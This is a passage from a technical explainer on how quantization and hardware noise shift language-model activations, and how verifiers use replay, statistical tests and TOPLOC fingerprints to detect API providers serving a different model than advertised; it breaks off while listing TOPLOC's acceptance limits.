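# Quantization Drift in Neural Network Activations and the Detection of Model Substitution

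## What is being checked, and what counts as substitution

Quantization means storing or computing the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. A quantized model needs less memory and often runs faster, so it costs less to serve, and its answers are usually close to the original's, though not identical. Lower precision shifts the intermediate values the network computes, and this shift is called quantization drift. Model substitution is when a company sells access to one model but runs another. Drift, substitution and hardware noise can each make a served model's numbers differ from those of a trusted copy, so anyone who finds a difference has to work out what caused it.

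Few people run large language models themselves. Most send a prompt to a company through an application programming interface (API), pay by the amount of text, and get back an answer with a claim about which model wrote it. Nothing in this exchange proves the claim. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that providers have a structural incentive to substitute a smaller or lower-precision model, because it makes answers much cheaper to produce and the risk of detection has so far been low.

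*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in hosted models, reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited nine companies that served Meta's openly published Llama models in mid-2024. Of the 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model), 11 gave output distributions that differed from those of Meta's own weights. Such differences can have causes other than cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions providers that reroute requests to a less busy variant under heavy load, and Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its own serving software had degraded answers for weeks. A failed audit indicates "inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions", in the words of *KBF* (2026), but does not establish a motive.

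The provider is the party that runs the model. The verifier is the party that checks, and may be a customer, an outside auditor or the provider's own quality team. The reference is the verifier's trusted copy of the declared model.

### From prompt to answer, and back again

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation (or hidden state), and passes it to the next layer; in current models the vector has some 4,000 entries or more. From the last activation the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

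P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probability more evenly across tokens as it rises. The serving software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit. The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step, it stores intermediate values for the earlier tokens in the KV cache, which a provider can quantize separately from the weights.

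*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into continuous steps and discrete choices. In the continuous steps, a tiny numerical difference at the start usually stays tiny. But choosing a token is discrete, so when two tokens nearly tie for first place, a difference in the last digits can swap them, and from then on the two runs continue different texts. Running the prompt again and comparing answers therefore fails as a check. When Cai and colleagues tried it with two small open models at temperature zero, the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from their own machine across 100 prompts.

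Replay avoids this problem. The verifier feeds the finished text, prompt and answer together, through the reference in one pass and gets the reference's logits and activations at every position. Because the provider and verifier have processed exactly the same tokens, an early disagreement cannot lead to different wording later. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the single pass has three to five times the throughput of generating the text token by token.

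Replay requires the weights, so it works only for openly published models and for providers who check their own traffic. A customer of a closed model can at most compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior, which can reveal a change but cannot show that the model was originally the right one.

### What the verifier gets to look at

Every API returns text, but text is a coarse signal. Karvonen and colleagues found that a slightly misconfigured model often picks the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time, and a matching token gives no direct evidence of which model produced it. How much can be detected from text also depends on the model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier of character patterns distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit output almost perfectly for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, but did no better than chance for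 the 8-billion-weight version.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax output, normally for the few likeliest tokens. These give far more information than the chosen tokens alone, because a probability can change when the chosen token does not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning the top 20, and Anthropic and Mistral as returning none. Providers can also stop returning them, and several restricted such features after researchers used them to extract parts of proprietary models.

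Ordinary APIs do not return activations. For a verifier to compare them, the provider has to change its serving software to send a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations that is typically 5 to 20 bytes per token. The verifier then gets a continuous measurement at every token, including those where both models would have written the same word. The measurement covers the computation up to the logits but not the sampling, so a provider could take any text, run the correct model over it, and send a perfect fingerprint. Doing so would save no computation, however, and saving computation is the main reason to cheat.

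### Noise, declared quantization, undeclared change

Even an honest provider running exactly the declared model will not match the reference to the last digit. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly, and graphics chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and how many other customers' requests share a batch. This variation is runtime noise. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of batching alone, at temperature zero and in the common 16-bit format bf16. Across five models, between 0.3% and 1.3% of the generated tokens changed when a request ran inside a larger batch. At 0.5% per token, and if the changes were independent, a 200-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one changed token.

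Declared quantization is the second source of mismatch. Many services openly offer quantized models. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to chosen precision levels, and the labels in its *PublicEndpointQuantization* run from int4 to fp32, plus "unknown". An endpoint labeled int8 will drift from a 16-bit reference, but the customer has no grounds for complaint because the service declared the precision.

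All other cases are undeclared changes: a smaller model, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, altered sampling settings, or a quantized copy labeled as 16-bit. The quantized copy is numerically identical to an honestly labeled int8 endpoint. Only the declaration differs, so measuring the served model cannot by itself show whether a given amount of drift is legitimate.

Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Cai and colleagues count a quantized version of the advertised model as a substitution, and Guo and colleagues treat 8-bit serving under a 16-bit claim as an attack. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), on the other hand, a model's identity consists of its family and its number of weights, so a 4-bit copy of the right model keeps its identity. Zhou and colleagues take a position in between. For them a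 service has integrity if, on every input x, the distance between the served distribution and the contracted one stays within an agreed margin:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

The margin ε allows for differences in batching, hardware and software, and quantization becomes a violation when it pushes the distance past ε. Somewhat oddly, a quantization mild enough to stay within ε is therefore not a violation, even if the customer paid for 16 bits. This definition merges what the provider ran with whether anyone could tell. The stricter usage, in which substitution means serving anything other than the declared configuration, keeps them separate.

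On the stricter usage, "drift or substitution?" has no single answer, because undeclared quantization is both. The question splits in two:

1. Can a verifier tell undeclared quantization from hardware noise?
2. Once the rules permit quantization, can a verifier tell any other change from it?

Being able to detect quantization does little to help a verifier detect other changes to a model when quantization is allowed. A method that detects 4-bit weights after a handful of tokens shows that 4-bit drift is large compared with noise. If 4-bit weights are allowed, the verifier has to detect a fine-tuned or tampered model despite that same large drift.

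### Verification as a statistical test

Karvonen and colleagues frame the check as a choice between two hypotheses. The honest hypothesis is that the provider followed a specification of the architecture, weights, numerical precision and sampling settings, and that any disagreement with the reference is benign noise. The alternative is that the provider departed from the specification in some way. Hidden quantization falls under the alternative because the specification includes numerical precision.

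The verifier replays the text through the reference model and scores each token by how far the provider and reference disagree. It then combines the scores of many tokens, usually by averaging, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance comes from runs known to be honest, ideally on several kinds of hardware, since the spread of their scores shows how much noise to expect.

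Which runs count as honest is partly a matter of choice. For one of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that another standard software library, running the correct weights at the correct precision, produced disagreements about as large as those from quantizing the KV cache to 8 bits. They left that library out of the honest pool and wrote that end users must decide whether to accept such differences as noise. They also suggest a shortcut: deliberately quantize the cache of a single reference and use the resulting disagreement as the limit of what to accept. A verifier who does this has settled the first question by choice for that kind of quantization, and has moved on to the second.

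The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest runs that the test flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dishonest runs that it misses. Raising the tolerance lowers the FPR and raises the false negative rate. To compare detectors without fixing a tolerance, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of dishonest runs caught against the FPR at every tolerance. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Chauvin and colleagues compute their AUC by comparing a model with itself 1,000 times and with an altered version 1,000 times, then measuring how much the two sets of scores overlap.

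A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because dishonest batches may be rare and honest ones numerous. At an FPR of 1%, a verifier who makes 3,000 checks a day accuses an honest provider 30 times a day. Guo and colleagues, who plan for about that many checks, set their tolerance so high that they estimate fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 requests. This estimate is an extrapolation, since none of the honest requests in their experiments set off an alarm. At that tolerance, they catch only 1.3% of 8-bit requests in the hardest case, so they rely on a cheating provider to cheat often.

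### An invented example

Suppose honest tokens have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a substitute's tokens have mean 0.3 and the same standard deviation. These numbers are invented, and real scores are less regular. A single token provides almost no evidence, since a difference of 0.3 is small compared with a standard deviation of 1. But the average of n independent tokens has a standard error of 1/√n. With 100 tokens that is 0.1, so the two means are 3 standard errors apart. If the tolerance for a batch's average is 0.23, the check flags about 1% of honest batches and about three quarters of the substitute's.

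If the rules permit a quantized model whose scores have mean 0.25, the tolerance must rise above 0.25, or the verifier will accuse providers who followed the rules. The substitute's mean is still 0.3, but it must now be distinguished from the worst permitted case, which is 0.05 away. For 0.05 to equal 3 standard errors, the standard error must fall to 1/60, which takes 3,600 tokens, 36 times as many as when the gap was 0.3.

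The number of tokens a verifier needs grows with the inverse square of the average score, and this is not specific to the example. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) analyses the best possible test for a small change in a model's weights, and finds that the smallest detectable change also shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. A dishonest provider can exploit this without any help from the rules by substituting on a random fraction of requests, as Cai and colleagues describe. If the provider in the example does so on one request in five, its average score drops from 0.3 to 0.06, and the verifier needs 2,500 tokens instead of 100.

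Checking more tokens solves both of those cases but takes more computation. It does not help against a substitute whose mean is 0.2, which is inside the tolerance. Averaging over more tokens tends to bring the result closer to 0.2, so the substitute passes more reliably. A different score might catch it if the substitute's errors differ in shape or direction from those of quantization.

Measurements by Guo and colleagues suggest how much difference a real tolerance would have to allow. They compared each served model with a full-precision reference and counted the tokens at which the two probability lists differed by more than 0.1 in total variation distance, meaning that more than a tenth of the probability had to move to turn one list into the other. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, an honest 16-bit run exceeded this threshold at 0.017% of tokens, an 8-bit version (fp8) at 1.7%, and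 the 8-billion-weight model substituted for it at 11%. The substitute's rate is about 650 times that of the 16-bit run, but only 6.5 times that of the 8-bit version if 8-bit serving is permitted. That margin is still comfortable, but a model with a ninth of the weights is a crude substitute, and even the subtlest one they tested was less than half the size of the original. A light fine-tune of the correct model could well fall below 1.7%.

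The verifier can use a tighter tolerance if the provider declares the exact quantized file and the verifier holds the same file. Replaying the text through that file removes the permitted drift from the comparison, leaving only runtime noise, so the second question reduces to the first. A label giving the number of bits is not enough, because different procedures round the same weights to different values, and a verifier who knows only the bit count has to set a tolerance wide enough for all of them. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, quantized their two 8-billion-weight models to 4 bits with one software tool, but it did not support Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they used a ready-made 4-bit version of that model from another source.

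## How lower precision shifts a network's activations

A verifier who lacks the provider's exact quantized file has to judge how far rounding can legitimately move a model's activations, and whether that movement differs from hardware noise. Both answers depend on how a computer stores a number with more digits than its format can hold.

### Floating-point and integer formats

Language models mostly compute in floating point, the binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives the power of two, and a mantissa that holds the digits. For example, 0.361 is 1.444 × 2⁻², so the exponent is −2 and the mantissa has to hold 0.444. In bf16, the sign takes 1 bit, the exponent 8 and the mantissa 7. The mantissa takes 10 bits in fp16, another 16-bit format, and 23 bits in the 32-bit format fp32. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes bf16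 as the most prone of the three to catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves little except rounding error.

The bf16 format has 7 mantissa bits, so neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, and rounding changes a number by at most 1/256, or about 0.4%. The spacing doubles with every power of two, so the same percentage limit applies to large and small numbers. The usual fp8 format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, which raises the limit to 1/16, or about 6%. For example, 0.361 becomes roughly 0.3613 in bf16 and 0.375 in fp8.

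Integer quantization uses an evenly spaced grid instead. The software picks a scale s, divides each number by s and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. To use the number again, it multiplies the stored value by s. Symmetric int4 allows whole numbers from −7 to 7 and int8 from −127 to 127, so a common choice for s is the largest absolute value in the set divided by 7 or 127. Every number can then be off by up to s/2, which hardly matters for a number near the maximum but can round a small one to zero. Many schemes therefore give each row of a weight matrix, or each group of 32, 64 or 128 weights, its own scale, so that a large weight coarsens the grid only for the weights that share its scale.

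A model "running in bf16" still does some of its arithmetic in 32 bits. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports, from a check of the machine instructions, that most of the main kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip) calculate in fp32 on an Nvidia A100 and round the result to 16 bits only at the end. Attention, described below, is the exception because its arithmetic also introduces noticeable error. As a rule of thumb, each operation rounds its output once, by at most 0.4%.

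### One neuron at 4 and 8 bits

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Take the weights (0.82, −0.31, 0.05, −0.64) and the input (1.2, 0.7, −3.0, 0.4):

0.984 − 0.217 − 0.150 − 0.256 = 0.361

For int4 the scale is 0.82/7, about 0.117. Dividing the weights by it gives 7, −2.65, 0.43 and −5.46, which round to 7, −3, 0 and −5. Multiplying back by the scale gives weights of 0.82, −0.351, 0 and −0.586, and the neuron's output is about 0.504 instead of 0.361. Nearly all of the error comes from the third weight. Rounding it from 0.05 to zero is a small change, but its input is −3.0, so the output rises by 0.15. The errors from the second and fourth weights, −0.029 and +0.022, almost cancel. At int8 the same procedure gives an output of 0.356.

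The expected size of the error follows from the scale. A weight can fall anywhere between two grid points, so its rounding error δ is roughly uniform between −s/2 and s/2. Its mean is zero and its variance is

(1/s) ∫ δ² dδ = s²/12, with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2.

The output error is the sum of δᵢxᵢ over all inputs. If the rounding errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(output error) = (s²/12) · Σ xᵢ² = (s²/12) · ‖x‖²

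In the example, ‖x‖², the squared length of the input, is 1.44 + 0.49 + 9 + 0.16 = 11.09. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.113 at int4 and 0.006 at int8, so the observed errors of 0.143 and 0.005 are within the normal range. The formula slightly overstates the error because the largest weight always lands exactly on the grid. Rounding the output to bf16 would move it by at most 0.001. The typical int8 error is about six times that limit, and the typical int4 error is more than a hundred times.

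### What GPTQ and AWQ minimize

Plain rounding to the nearest grid point keeps each weight as close as possible to its original value. The widely used methods GPTQ and AWQ accept larger changes to the weights in exchange for smaller changes to the output. Both run a sample of text through the model, collect the inputs X that each layer receives, and look for quantized weights Ŵ that make the squared difference between the layer's outputs small:

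‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. In the example, storing the weights as 7, −4, 0 and −6 gives an output of 0.375. This is off by 0.014, compared with 0.143 for plain rounding, even though these weights are about twice as far from the originals. Compensating is harder in real calibration than in this single-input example, because real calibration uses many inputs and no adjustment suits them all.

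AWQ finds input positions with large activations. It multiplies the weights there by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged but reduces the rounding error. With a factor of 4 on the third position, the weight 0.05 becomes 0.20, which rounds to 2 steps of the grid instead of 0, and the input becomes −0.75. The output is 0.328, off by 0.033.

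The same model at 4 bits can have quite different errors depending on who quantized it. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures this error with a signal-to-noise ratio, the energy (sum of squares) of a layer's correct output divided by the energy of its error. The paper splits the ratio into the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, how strongly the inputs excite the weights, and how strongly they excite the rounding errors. In the plain int4 example, the weights have about 165 times the energy of their rounding errors, but the output has only 6.4 times the energy of its error, because the largest input is multiplied by a weight that was rounded to zero.

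In experiments, reducing the number of bits mostly affected the size of the weight errors relative to the weights, while the choice of method also affected how closely those errors aligned with the inputs. At 3 bits, AWQ's weight errors were relatively small but aligned more with the inputs, whereas GPTQ's main weakness was larger weight errors. Among an encyclopedia sample, a commonsense test and school math problems, the math problems gave the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at 3 bits because their activations amplified the rounding errors most. If a verifier sets a tolerance on encyclopedia text, an honest 3-bit provider may therefore exceed it on math.

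### How the error travels through the layers

Current language models are transformers, which process each token in a series of blocks. A block contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's activation instead of replacing it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

This running total is the residual stream. An error that one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer happens to cancel it. *RDQ* (2026) points out that calibration methods which tune every layer on clean inputs therefore tune for inputs the layers never receive in the finished model, where all earlier layers have added their own errors. It also reports that variance per layer grows about 6.5-fold from the start of the network to the end, and concludes that later layers are more sensitive to quantization.

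Errors from earlier layers also change what the later ones compute, so they can grow or shrink along the way. Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe this with a recurrence:

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗ · Rₗ + Qₗ

R is the energy of the accumulated error divided by the energy of the correct activation, Q is the new error from the current block, and G is the factor by which the block amplifies or dampens the error it receives. For illustration, suppose Q is 0.1% in each of 32 blocks. After the last block, R is 3.2% if G is 1 in every block, 7.5% if G is 1.05, and 1.6% if G is 0.95.

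Zhou, Cao and colleagues measured these quantities in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. They passed clean activations through each quantized block and quantized activations through each original block. Errors carried over from earlier blocks made up most of the total at every depth, though new errors were noticeable in the early layers. In the middle layers, the small models kept amplifying the error, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly reduced. Given only the measured G and Q, the recurrence reproduced the observed error closely (R² of 0.98 on one test set and 0.92 on another). At 4 bits, the smallest model kept 71% of its above-chance benchmark performance and the largest kept 98%. These measurements cover weight quantization only.

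Before each attention and feed-forward step, a transformer rescales the activation vector to a standard size. This normalization removes errors that change only the vector's length, but passes on changes in its direction. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, found that quantization is detectable mostly from the vector's direction. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of four models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, to tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions apart. At the last token of a prompt, accuracy rose from chance (33%) before the first quantized layer to nearly 100% right after it, and stayed above 80% in the final third of the network. Classifiers that used only the vector's length reached at most about 60%, while those that used only its direction did as well as those that used the full vector.

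### Rounding activations and the KV cache

The provider can quantize weights and activations, separately or together. Weight quantization happens once, before deployment, and its errors are stored in the model file. Activation quantization happens during each run, usually with a scale computed from the current activations. It lets the chip multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the arithmetic itself takes less compute.

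Activations are hard to quantize because a few are much larger than the rest. Suppose the largest value in a vector is 300 and most of the others are around 1. The int8 scale is then 300/127, about 2.4, and every value with magnitude below 1.18 rounds to zero. According to *PhaseQuant* (2026), certain tokens acquire much larger activations than ordinary ones and dominate the residual stream, so a single coarse grid has to represent both the accumulated total and the small update from the current layer. One remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding, which spreads a large value over many entries, and to undo the rotation afterwards.

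Quantizing activations to 8 bits usually does little damage. In *ResCom* (2026), a Llama 3 model whose 8 billion weights were already quantized had a perplexity of 6.499 with 16-bit activations, 6.503 with 8-bit, 6.552 with 6-bit and 7.708 with 4-bit. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compared weight and activation quantization. With 8-bit activations, accuracy was about the same whether the weights had 8 bits, 16 bits or full precision, which suggests that activation quantization reduces accuracy more than weight quantization does. Models built without a residual stream also degraded less at low activation precision, as one would expect if the shared grid is the problem.

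KV-cache quantization affects only the attention step. For each token, attention computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. The KV cache stores the keys and values, and every later token reads them, so an error in one cached entry affects the rest of the text.

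Ordinary rounding errors also accumulate in the cache. Ong and colleagues found that errors in the largest activations of a bf16 model grew with token position, though only moderately over about 2,000 tokens. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared fp16 runs with and without a cache, which should be mathematically identical, and found that they diverged every time. The divergence disappeared in fp32. Copying the residual stream from one run into the other did not remove the divergence, even at all layers at once, which suggests that the error persists in the cache. The error first grew sharply at layer 1 in two of the three models studied and was spread over all layers in the third.

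### When a small error changes the text

At the end of the network, the accumulated error shifts the logits. Whether this changes the output depends on the margin m, the logit of the leading token minus that of its closest rival. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) treats weight quantization as noise η added to this margin:

m′ = m + η

The token flips when m′ falls below zero, so flips occur mostly where the margin was already small. In tests with AI agents, flips usually led to mistakes that the original model had also sometimes made, and only 0.18% were new. A quantized model's text can therefore look much like the original model's flawed outputs.

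*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured margins in a network that picks an answer in a single pass instead of generating text. The table lists its results beside the predicted error of the four-weight neuron above.

| Bits per weight | Neuron: predicted standard deviation | *Sirius-Tiamat*: standard deviation of margin error | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
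| 5 | 0.053 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.263 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

From 6 bits down, each bit removed makes the margin error 1.7 to 1.9 times as large, a little less than the doubling that the formula predicts. The 8-bit version used one scale per channel and the others used one per 32 weights, so the first row is not quite comparable. At low precision the error also lowers the margin on average, by about 0.4 at 4 bits and more than 1.2 at 3 bits. If the variation around that average is normally distributed, a decision with a margin of 1 has roughly a one-in-three chance of flipping at 4 bits and practically none at 8.

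Quantization changes a text generator's predictions more at some tokens than at others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a bf16 model and its 3-bit AWQ version, given the same math problems and the same preceding text. The probabilities differed most where the quantized model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", at which a line of reasoning can branch, and hardly differed on tokens that carry out the calculation.

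Once a single token differs, the two texts diverge. In one test of 100 prompts, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that changing a model's floating-point precision changed the answer to 59 of them, even though the software always chose the likeliest token. For 24 of the 59, the answers also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

### Why honest runs differ

Runtime noise also comes from rounding. The order of additions matters because a small number added to a very large one can be rounded away. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different sums.

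The order of additions can change with the size of the batch of requests, which varies with demand. With a large batch, each core of a graphics chip can add up one complete sum on its own. With a small one, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the partial results, which changes the order. The same request can therefore give different logits a minute later. A common alternative explanation is that the order depends on which core finishes first, but Thinking Machines argues that this is not true of the operations a language model uses to generate text. Running exactly the same batch twice on the same machine gives exactly the same result.

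Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that keep the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

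Different chips and software versions add to the noise. Ong and colleagues note that the implementation of attention and the way a provider splits a model across chips do too. Karvonen and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. The number format determines how much these differences matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran four models on two and on four chips and found the predicted probabilities roughly 6 to 7 times less stable in bf16 than in fp16 on a set of math problems. That is close to the factor of 8 expected from fp16's three extra mantissa bits.

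Changing a single kernel can shift a network's activations enough to change its output. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran an int8 version of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on one chip and swapped only the kernel that multiplies activations by weights. The two kernels produced different text for all 64 prompts. When Chen fed both the same text, their top-ranked tokens differed at 4.7% of 16,384 positions. The rate was 34% in the tenth of positions with the smallest margins between the top two tokens, and zero above a margin of about 9. In a separate test with fp8 numbers, two kernels gave different results for 8% of sums of 512 terms and 53% of sums of 32,768 terms, because the order of addition has more chances to affect a longer sum.

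Replay can add noise of its own, because it processes the text in one pass while the provider generated it token by token. Chen found that, with the kernel unchanged, this difference alone changed the preferred token at 8.6% of positions. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate a worst-case bound on such errors for each operation.

### Which errors repeat

For a given input, the error from quantized weights is the same on every run. The int4 neuron above gives about 0.504 for its input each time, however busy the server is, apart from tiny rounding differences. Batch-dependent noise would move the bf16 version by about 0.001, and not always in the same direction. Averaging the results of a hundred runs on the same input would reduce the batch noise but not the quantization error. The quantization error changes in size and sign with different inputs, but it always comes from the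 same altered weights, and the classifiers of Izawa and colleagues detect this regularity.

However, the pattern depends on how the model was quantized. Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their own precision from their activations. The models succeeded for the quantization methods they had trained on but failed for new ones, and even for the same method with a different number of weights sharing each scale factor. A verifier looking for a known pattern would have to know which quantization to look for.

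Activation and KV-cache quantization round values that already contain runtime noise, so a tiny difference between runs can push a value across a rounding boundary and change it by a full quantization step. The resulting error is partly the same on every run and partly different.

A difference in kernels can be just as repeatable as quantization. Each of Chen's two kernels reproduced its own output exactly after a restart. If a provider always uses one and the verifier always uses the other, their results differ in the same way every time, and repeating the test will not reveal that the cause is harmless. The verifier needs honest runs with the provider's kernel for comparison. The classifiers of Izawa and colleagues do not show whether a kernel difference can be distinguished from quantization, since their three categories were all precisions and none represented a different kernel or chip.

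Quantization drift is not always larger than the drift from a software change. Chen's kernel swap changed the preferred token at 4.7% of positions, whereas quantizing to 8 bits flipped 0.5% of the decisions in *Sirius-Tiamat*. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a verifier cannot assume that an 8-bit model can be distinguished from the promised model running on unfamiliar software.

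## TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

Runtime noise disturbs some activations far more than others, so a verifier can avoid much of it by comparing only the steadiest ones. In January 2025, Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI workloads on computers contributed from around the world, published TOPLOC, a method that does this. In their setup, one machine generates text and sends fingerprints along with it, and a second machine checks a random sample. The first machine's operator receives a reward if the sample passes and a penalty if it fails. Because the operator cannot predict which answers will be checked, they have an incentive to compute all of them honestly.

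### From activations to 258 bytes

Sending the activations themselves would take too much space. The last hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries of 2 bytes each, so 32 tokens produce about 262,000 bytes. A cryptographic hash would be much shorter, but it changes completely when one bit of its input changes, so runtime noise alone would make an honest provider fail. TOPLOC uses a summary that still allows an approximate comparison:

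1. Every 32 new tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest values in the last hidden state, by magnitude, along with their positions.
2. It encodes the positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends these with the text. The prompt gets a fingerprint of its own.
3. The verifier replays the text through the reference, finds its own 128 largest values, and looks up what the provider's polynomial gives at those positions.
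4. It accepts if the two sets of values are close enough.

Without the polynomial, each entry would need 4 bytes for its position and 2 for its value. The polynomial removes the need to store positions. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through any 128 points with different x-coordinates, and it has 128 coefficients. If x is the position and y the value, these coefficients are enough to compute the value at each position.

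TOPLOC reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as a whole number and fits the polynomial using modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. This arithmetic is exact, so it avoids the rounding errors that fitting in floating point would add. TOPLOC also replaces each position with its remainder after division by a number chosen so that all 128 positions have different remainders.

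Here is the procedure with three points and remainders modulo 11. Suppose the three largest values are 3, 7 and 5, at positions 12, 24 and 37. The positions leave remainders 1, 2 and 4, so the polynomial has to pass through (1, 3), (2, 7) and (4, 5). It is

P(x) = 2x² + 9x + 3 (mod 11)

At x = 4, this gives 32 + 36 + 3 = 71, which leaves a remainder of 5. The provider sends the coefficients 2, 9 and 3 and the divisor 11. Suppose the verifier finds its largest values at the same positions, but noise has made the third one 6 instead of 5. It evaluates P at 1, 2 and 4, gets 3, 7 and 5, and finds that the third value differs by 1.

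If the verifier's third-largest value were at position 39 instead, it would evaluate P(6) and get 8, which is unrelated to any activation. With real 16-bit values, such an arbitrary number almost always has the wrong exponent, so the comparison also detects disagreements about which entries are largest. The verifier has to evaluate the polynomial because it cannot compare coefficients directly. For example, encoding the values 3, 7 and 6 gives 4x² + 3x + 7, in which every coefficient differs from those of P.

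A real TOPLOC fingerprint takes 258 bytes, made up of 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte divisor. That is about 8 bytes per token, roughly a thousandth of the size of the activations. In the examples for the library that Ong and colleagues released, the first two bytes hold the divisor 65,497, a prime slightly larger than the bit pattern of any finite bf16 value read as an integer.

### Why the largest values

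Ong and colleagues attribute most errors in bf16 transformers to exact zeros, which appear when an update to the residual stream cancels the value already there. Suppose an entry is 1.5 and the update is −1.5 in one run but −1.492, the neighboring bf16 number, in another. The first run gets 0 and the second about 0.008. The absolute difference is tiny, but the stored exponents are far apart, 0 in the first run and 120 in the second.

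The order of the same two updates makes no difference to an entry of 40. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so both runs round to 38.5. Changing the order of additions therefore tends to leave large values unchanged but often changes small ones.

To test this, Ong and colleagues took the 2,048th generated token from 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the exponents from generation and replay. The percentages below come from their counts.

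| Largest values compared per token | Exponents that differ | Exponents off by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.80% | 0 |
| 128 | 0.51% | 1 |
| 256 | 1.93% | 1 |
| 512 | 2.08% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.21% | 2 |
| 2,048 | 2.41% | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 8.51% | 16,071 |

The smaller half of the entries has a clearly higher error rate than the larger half, although the rate does not rise at every step. About 15% of the exponents in the smaller half differ, and that half contains all but 6 of the 16,071 extreme errors. These errors are the size expected when one run has a zero and the other does not.

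Taking fewer values has a drawback, because two entries of nearly equal size can trade places at the cutoff, and these swaps affect a larger share of a short list than of a long one. A list of all 4,096 entries would have no cutoff. Ong and colleagues found that the typical mismatch was about a tenth of the worst one.

### The acceptance rule

For each of its 128 positions, the verifier compares the exponent of its own value with the exponent the polynomial gives. If the exponents match, it also records the difference between the mantissas, counted in steps of the number format. In bf16 it rejects the fingerprint if any of these limits is exceeded:

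- more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ;
- the mean mantissa difference is above 10 steps;
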